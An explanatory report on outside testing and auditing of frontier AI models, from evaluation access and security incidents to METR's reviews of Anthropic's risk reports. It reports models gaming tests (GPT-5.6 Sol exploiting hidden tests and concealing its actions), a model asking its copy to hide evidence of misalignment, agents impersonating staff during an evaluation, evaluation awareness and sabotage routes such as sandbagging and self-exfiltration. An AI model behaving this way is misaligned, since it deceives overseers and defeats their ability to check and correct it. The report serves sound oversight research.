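Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that frontier models are now in that position. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, have speculated in their chains of thought that they were being tested. Apollo Research calls this verbalised evaluation awareness.

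An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the model o3 suggests that suspecting an evaluation makes a model behave better. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A model can also represent something internally without writing it down. Anthropic trained probes on the activations of Mythos Preview and found signs of unverbalised evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote about such awareness in 0.8%. An outsider who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of those cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

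Apollo Research therefore recommends that evaluators get, at a minimum, access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also recommends that if a company can suppress its model's suspicion that it is being tested, outsiders should be able to test the model in that state, and that outsiders should get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

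The demand for equal access is the strongest. If a company supports a safety claim with an experiment on activations, an outsider without access to those activations cannot check the result. The case for white-box access by default is less complete. The o3 experiment gives the clearest evidence that suspicion changes behaviour, but it required only editing the model's reasoning, which a company could allow without exposing weights or activations. The 6.5% figure depends on a probe having correctly identified "awareness", which nobody can check directly.

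Apollo Research also wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, materially affects every black-box result. That seems too strong for claims about a separate filter, because whether the filter blocks a request doesn't depend on whether the model detects a test. The assumption is sensible for claims about deception, though Apollo Research would itself benefit from the access it recommends.

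### The security cost of letting outsiders in

Companies have a serious reason to limit access. Each person who has it could leak, lose or misuse what they are given. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Hurel and colleagues' taskforce mapped these risks with 39 experts and support from Google. It lists seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of it from inside knowledge, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. The taskforce rated each type of access against each risk. It rated permission to modify a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety training.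 It rated queries and evaluation results as the least dangerous overall, but it found no type of access free of risk, and rated even plain querying "high" for bypassing safeguards.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues describe some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of their real examples did not come from an audit. The closest to an audit is the leak of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Its full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against sending researchers a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them run approved operations on the company's own servers or work on a locked-down machine in its offices.

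The taskforce recommends controls of this kind:

- computing environments from which nobody can export anything
- logs of each session
- credentials that expire automatically
- vetting of evaluators' staff
- contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches.

It makes developers responsible for the technical controls and both sides jointly responsible for nearly everything else. It also recommends adopting a shared vocabulary for access, setting common standards for granting and revoking it, and regularly revising the risk ratings as incidents become known.

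Some of these measures could weaken an audit. The taskforce wants developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which would guard against copying of the model but also show the company what the evaluator is testing. The company could then train its model to do well on those tests, so anyone who monitors the queries should not be involved in building or training the model. Charnock and colleagues note that privacy-preserving tools must also become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

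In February 2026 METR described the six-level confidentiality system it uses as an evaluator. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know what it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information, as can betting on public prediction markets.

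METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the months that followed. In March, a researcher without sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of free credits that the developer had given METR for public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work involves heavy use and frequent odd errors.

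In May hackers began a sustained campaign against METR, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed one of its databases to queries through a bug in an online tool. The database was not supposed to hold sensitive material, but it contained some outputs from sensitive models. METR took the tool offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher later found and reported. The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR believes they did not find the bug or reach any private data. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems.

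The attackers took an API key and, in May, might have reached a set of model outputs. Neither incident involved weights or activations. Evaluators hold API keys and outputs even with black-box access, so a company that had refused METR anything deeper would have been just as exposed. The incidents are a better argument for well-funded security at evaluators than for shallow access, though the expense may keep small groups out of the field.

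Another danger, which the taskforce largely set aside, is that the model itself may misbehave while outsiders test it. All three break-ins that Anthropic found involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates its models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026 agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, but reached no private data. Controls on who may log in would not have prevented this, because the intruder was the model under test. Evaluators of capable agents also need a properly sealed test environment, and a leak may harm third parties who never agreed to take part.

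### What deeper access does not fix

Goyal and colleagues also found that access to a model's hidden layers didn't make their lie detectors reliable on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access to those layers, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average fell to 0.67. In one setting, where models under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored slightly below 0.5.

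Extra transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie at every level of hidden-layer access. Deeper access also lowered it in the setting with the worst results. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of the training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor who saw only the 0.99 score would have badly overestimated how well the detector would do elsewhere.

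Any evaluation covers only certain tasks, tools and ways of asking, and the auditor then has to predict how the model will behave with others. White-box methods can find failures that ordinary prompting misses, so a clean result is stronger evidence when they are used, but nobody has a method for showing that a search was complete. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company may keep working on the model during a 20-day evaluation, so a longer and more careful test can describe a version that customers never use.

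Auditors also need some access after a model is released. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring companies to give outside evaluators the least-restricted versions of their models, along with chains of thought, for monitoring once the models are on the market. Logs of real use would also help, because they contain requests the auditor didn't think to test.

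## What were outside testers allowed to do before model releases?

Before a release, outside testers have usually had API access to the model for between three working days and a few weeks, under terms that let the company review what they published. Since 2023, some companies have begun to share more, including raw chains of thought and versions of the model without safeguards. Testing time has not reliably increased, though, and there are very few public cases of an outsider's finding changing a release.

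### The pilots of 2023

In August 2022, about seven months before launching GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of dates that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. One group, ARC Evals (renamed METR in December 2023), received several early versions of the model and looked for risky abilities such as power-seeking.

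ARC Evals tested a somewhat weaker version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune it. The group never had the version OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgement would require tests of the released version, including fine-tuning by ARC Evals itself.

ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. METR later said that the two exercises should not be considered audits, although some people had taken them that way. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation, and its findings were not formally expected to inform the release decisions. METR called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations, and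 said its main aim was to develop tests that other evaluators and auditors could use.

Regular outside testing did not follow immediately. METR seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year. In the first half of 2024, the only recent public example of a company giving a named outside evaluator a model before release was Google DeepMind, which had given UK AISI minimal access. Google also paid unnamed groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" and let them turn off its safety filters. The British government and the press had reported that companies at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 promised AISI early access, but the summit's statement on safety testing contained no specific promise.

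Part of the difficulty was practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support, and that it was hard to keep an unreleased model running for outsiders while rebuilding the systems the model ran on.

### The first joint government test

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Its first published evaluation appeared that November. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cybersecurity and software, and tried to get past its safeguards.

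The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at the non-expert level and 36% at the next level up, "apprentice". It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. Jailbreaks produced "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes said this was consistent with what researchers already knew about other AI systems.

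The institutes also tested the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, and said these comparisons were intended only to show relative improvement. Readers could therefore use the published numbers to compare the new model with the others, but not to judge whether it was safe enough to release. FedScoop reports no change to the model or its safeguards as a result of the tests.

### Eight companies in 2025

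The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how eight of them used outside testers in 2025. It relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Least-restricted version shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, CAISI and UK AISI | More than two weeks, at most three | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
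| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | Early snapshot; safeguards not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | More than three weeks, at most five | Filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
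| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | | |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | | |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | | |

xAI has the best entry on paper, with the longest access and no safeguards in the way. But the information comes from xAI itself, which did not name the testers, so nobody else can ask them what they found. OpenAI's entry reports less time but is more useful, because readers can look up most of the groups and what they tested.

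Google let its outside testers choose their own methods. The testers then gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's staff rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's testers needed the company's approval to publish anything from the period before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into the system card. Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released.

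The blank entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mean that the institute found no mention of outside testing. Some may have taken place, but without a known record of it, readers have little more reason to rely on the companies' claims than if there had been none.

OpenAI's outside tests ended after the company had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff, whereas xAI and Z.ai said theirs ended before they had deployed their models that widely internally. METR had argued in a January 2025 piece in its *Updates* that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. A test that ends a week before the public launch comes too late if the danger is that a model steals its own weights or sabotages research inside the company.

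### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or models soon after it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

Tests of ability can't show what a model can do if it deliberately performs badly. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to have done this. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But a model's written reasoning is good evidence only if the company hasn't, for example, trained the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, and an outsider with only API access can't check that.

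To address this kind of problem, METR asked OpenAI a set of questions about the model, called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. METR relied on OpenAI's word and did not see the evidence behind the answers.

This was an advance on the 2023 pilots. An evaluator can compare a specific written answer with later evidence, and giving a false answer is riskier for a company than saying nothing. The public knows that OpenAI's answers mattered but can't make this comparison, because it doesn't know exactly what OpenAI said. Lucas Sato of METR explained that the published report left out details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report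 to OpenAI.

Sato added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that a review by OpenAI was reasonable because METR did not intend the report as formal oversight. This is a fair defence of METR, but it also means that the most thorough published test of its kind at the time was, by METR's own description, less than an audit. METR's progress report mentions no delay or change to GPT-5 as a result of its work.

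### Rivals as testers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. The models had already been released, but the tests showed that a developer could let a direct competitor test its models and publish the results.

A rival AI company has skills and computing power that most nonprofits lack, but it is a poor substitute for an independent auditor. It gains customers if the other company looks bad, and it has a reason to be lenient if the other company will test its models next. Both companies would also suffer from a standard that neither could meet. Neither is likely to show a competitor its training data or security records, so this kind of exchange will probably stay limited to testing how models behave.

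Testers that invest in the company they test raise a similar problem. Microsoft's red team was one of the nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, and miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

### Three working days, and a fix nobody outside confirmed

Later tests were often shorter than METR's three weeks with GPT-5. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. UK AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

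Apollo Research received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give any formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on 5 February. Apollo's decision had no visible effect on the release, whereas in financial auditing a refusal to give an opinion is a serious warning to investors.

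The best example of an outside finding that led to a change comes from the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. UK AISI judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and six hours of expert red teaming produced a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own red teaming confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that final version.

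The outsiders could therefore show that OpenAI's first set of safeguards failed, but not that the second set worked. The original attack took only six hours, so a useful retest might not have delayed the release by much. Transformer concedes that the new safeguards may well work, and that OpenAI also monitors users and can ban their accounts. It objects that OpenAI alone decided whether the evidence was good enough.

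Government testers also publish plainer judgements than they did in 2024. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, UK AISI judged that the model could attack small enterprise networks with weak security once it was already inside them. It found Opus 5 similar in this respect to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. That judgement is more useful to a security manager than a score of 36% on apprentice tasks. But it covers only the model's capabilities, and Anthropic still decides how to respond.

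### GPT-5.6 Sol: a failed measurement

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more access for testing GPT-5.6 Sol than it had given anyone in 2023. METR could use the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards, and could read raw chains of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about its main safety-related claims.

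METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

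The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating, as METR (2026) explained in its summary:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

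The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. It is also far longer than any task in the test, so it comes from extending a curve well past the data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems plausible, because a sudden leap far beyond other models would probably have shown up in those scores. But because METR's own measurement had failed, its conclusion depended partly on data from the company it was checking. The difficulty extends beyond Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model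 capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

METR focused more on Sol's capabilities than on its alignment, but OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done. METR found the disclosure somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking.

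The argument works only if worse behaviour is about as visible as milder behaviour. METR accepts that a model that hides its intentions well would leave fewer incidents to report. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training is teaching models to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

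OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had said much the same about the 2023 pilots.

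OpenAI launched Sol to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June, the day METR's summary appeared (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR mentions no delay or change resulting from its work, and nothing on record connects the limited launch to its findings. OpenAI did disclose the problem in its own system card. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI had replayed real coding tasks from its employees and found that in about one in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

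### Claude Opus 5.5: ten business days

Claude Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside evaluators. METR had API access for ten business days, half the time often needed according to the evaluators' own standard.

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tasks are useful evidence of what the model could do for researchers, but much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's research had already sped up, because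 that depends on what happened inside the company.

METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 was a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 rather than a sudden jump, according to *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* in the trade publication Diario TI. METR also found weaknesses on long tasks that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

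The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the version in Anthropic's system card. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's summary is a little more favorable to the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is probably true, but findings can be consistent with a claim even if the testing did not examine it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had used similar wording about METR's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for either model.

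Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 release, METR finished a separate review using internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't contradict the system card, which was about the part of any speed-up that AI had caused. But METR could hardly have reached this finding with ten days of API access. As with Sol, there is no public sign that METR's pre-release work delayed or altered Opus 5.5.

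### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Much less has been published about outside testing at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with a developer, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. Some came out months after the model's release. xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them, and METR evaluated Grok 4 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but the list includes no report on either model.

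Google and Meta let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, in February and March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, and METR deliberately did not tie the exercise to any release. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have dropped out without the public learning of it. The exercise was a large step for Meta, which had no documented outside testing of Llama 4, but it did not establish what outsiders check before Meta launches a product.

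There is no documented outside test of DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max before release, though METR has tested models from both companies without their involvement. Z.ai's claim that evaluators tested its model for scheming and offensive cyber ability before wide internal use rests on its own answer to a Future of Life Institute survey. Moonshot is the clearest exception among Chinese developers. The British and American institutes tested its Kimi K3 before the company published the weights, which it did on the date it had planned.

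## What have outside reviews of companies' risk reports and incidents found?

A reviewer of a company's risk report starts with the company's argument rather than its model. The reviewer reads the unredacted text, questions the staff behind it, asks for documents, and then says publicly which parts of the argument are sound. For example, if a pre-release tester finds that a model completes 36% of a set of cyber tasks, the reviewer asks whether that result is a good reason to call the risk "very low".

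METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way since 2025. It twice agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low, but objected to parts of the company's reasoning. In November 2026 it found that Anthropic's latest report had understated how much the company's research had sped up.

### The pilot review of 2025

Anthropic released its pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 as practice for obligations that its safety policy might create later. It published an internal review and METR's review alongside the report, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Customers were already using the two models the report covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so the reviews came too late to affect their launch.

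Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic gave three general reasons to doubt all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

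METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the internal material that Anthropic handed over:

- the unredacted report
- an unredacted draft of the review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team
- sample data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card
- the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold in its safety framework.

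METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, and followed up on some of the answers. It asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of the model, and how much the training might have discouraged the model from writing down its real reasoning. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls with key employees. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

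Testing the model would not have answered most of these questions, such as how the developer calibrated the monitors or whether an employee had complained.

METR agreed with Anthropic about each of the nine routes and the overall conclusion, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and stable goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing about it in its chain of thought, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion.

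Some of METR's smaller objections were good. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not execute complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, because how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with how capable it is. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff would then give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR answered that a patient model might do so anyway, to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

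An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones with Anthropic's report. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and dealt with others in conversation with METR. METR therefore improved the report before the public saw it, although it already accepted the conclusion of the argument it helped improve.

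### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the pilot report. METR used four criteria:

- **Scope:** what sort of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
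- **Materiality:** whether the missing passages mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The pilot's redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the status of some internal research. METR found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had not changed anything else.

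The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned how much Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model, and how much Opus 4.1 had improved on Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It also gave some details about the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1.

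METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to five redacted passages in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, and METR thought one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without teaching the public much about the risk, though Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

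This is useful work that readers could not do themselves. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave METR in private correspondence, some of which affected METR's opinion.

### Opus 4.6: agreement with more reservations

METR published its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model's release. METR reviewed two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one (METR, 2026). Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

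METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No company has that evidence before it releases a model, so the same review in January would presumably have been less reassuring.

One of METR's two main objections was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the staged scenarios in Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, and that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere. METR suspected that they had missed more. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR recorded its agreement as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely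 to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR withdrew or softened several objections after private explanations. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

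Anthropic also told METR about flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Readers could not have reached either conclusion from Anthropic's report alone.

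METR's next review was harsher. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This conclusion appeared in an updated version of the review, written after METR learned what changes Anthropic planned, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. The finding didn't establish that the risk was high, since a poorly supported claim can still be true, but it gave METR a reason to look at the underlying data.

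### The November finding

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

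Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the company below that threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems by then.

METR responded on 5 November with a review of that chapter and a separate, longer investigation of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, covering a wide range of subjects but not the most sensitive ones. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic.

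thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own analyses of some of the questions. METR also met frequently with two researchers whom it believed to know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. In a small number of cases Anthropic withheld something as too sensitive.

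METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, which is roughly two years of earlier progress per year.

The unreleased models raised this number. Anthropic had already reported 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi points out that one could still argue this from the public models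 alone.

Different choices of data and method gave quite different answers:

| Estimate | Current rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

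The last row combines the index with the other evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that not everyone agreed.

The result warrants caution because the index covers well-specified tasks whose outcomes are easy to check, and Anthropic may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it should. But METR seems not to have been looking for this result. According to thezvi, its team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

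### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but its use was growing no faster than before. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

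Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet make fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though they reported "signs of life" of such contributions. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and a company does not move twelve times as fast just because one person can do twelve times as much work, since that person may be waiting for an experiment to finish.

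METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident about this either. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the forecast is the hardest part of the report for an outsider to assess.

### Did METR contradict Anthropic?

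Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the August report than in the public one. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". ETV Bharat quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

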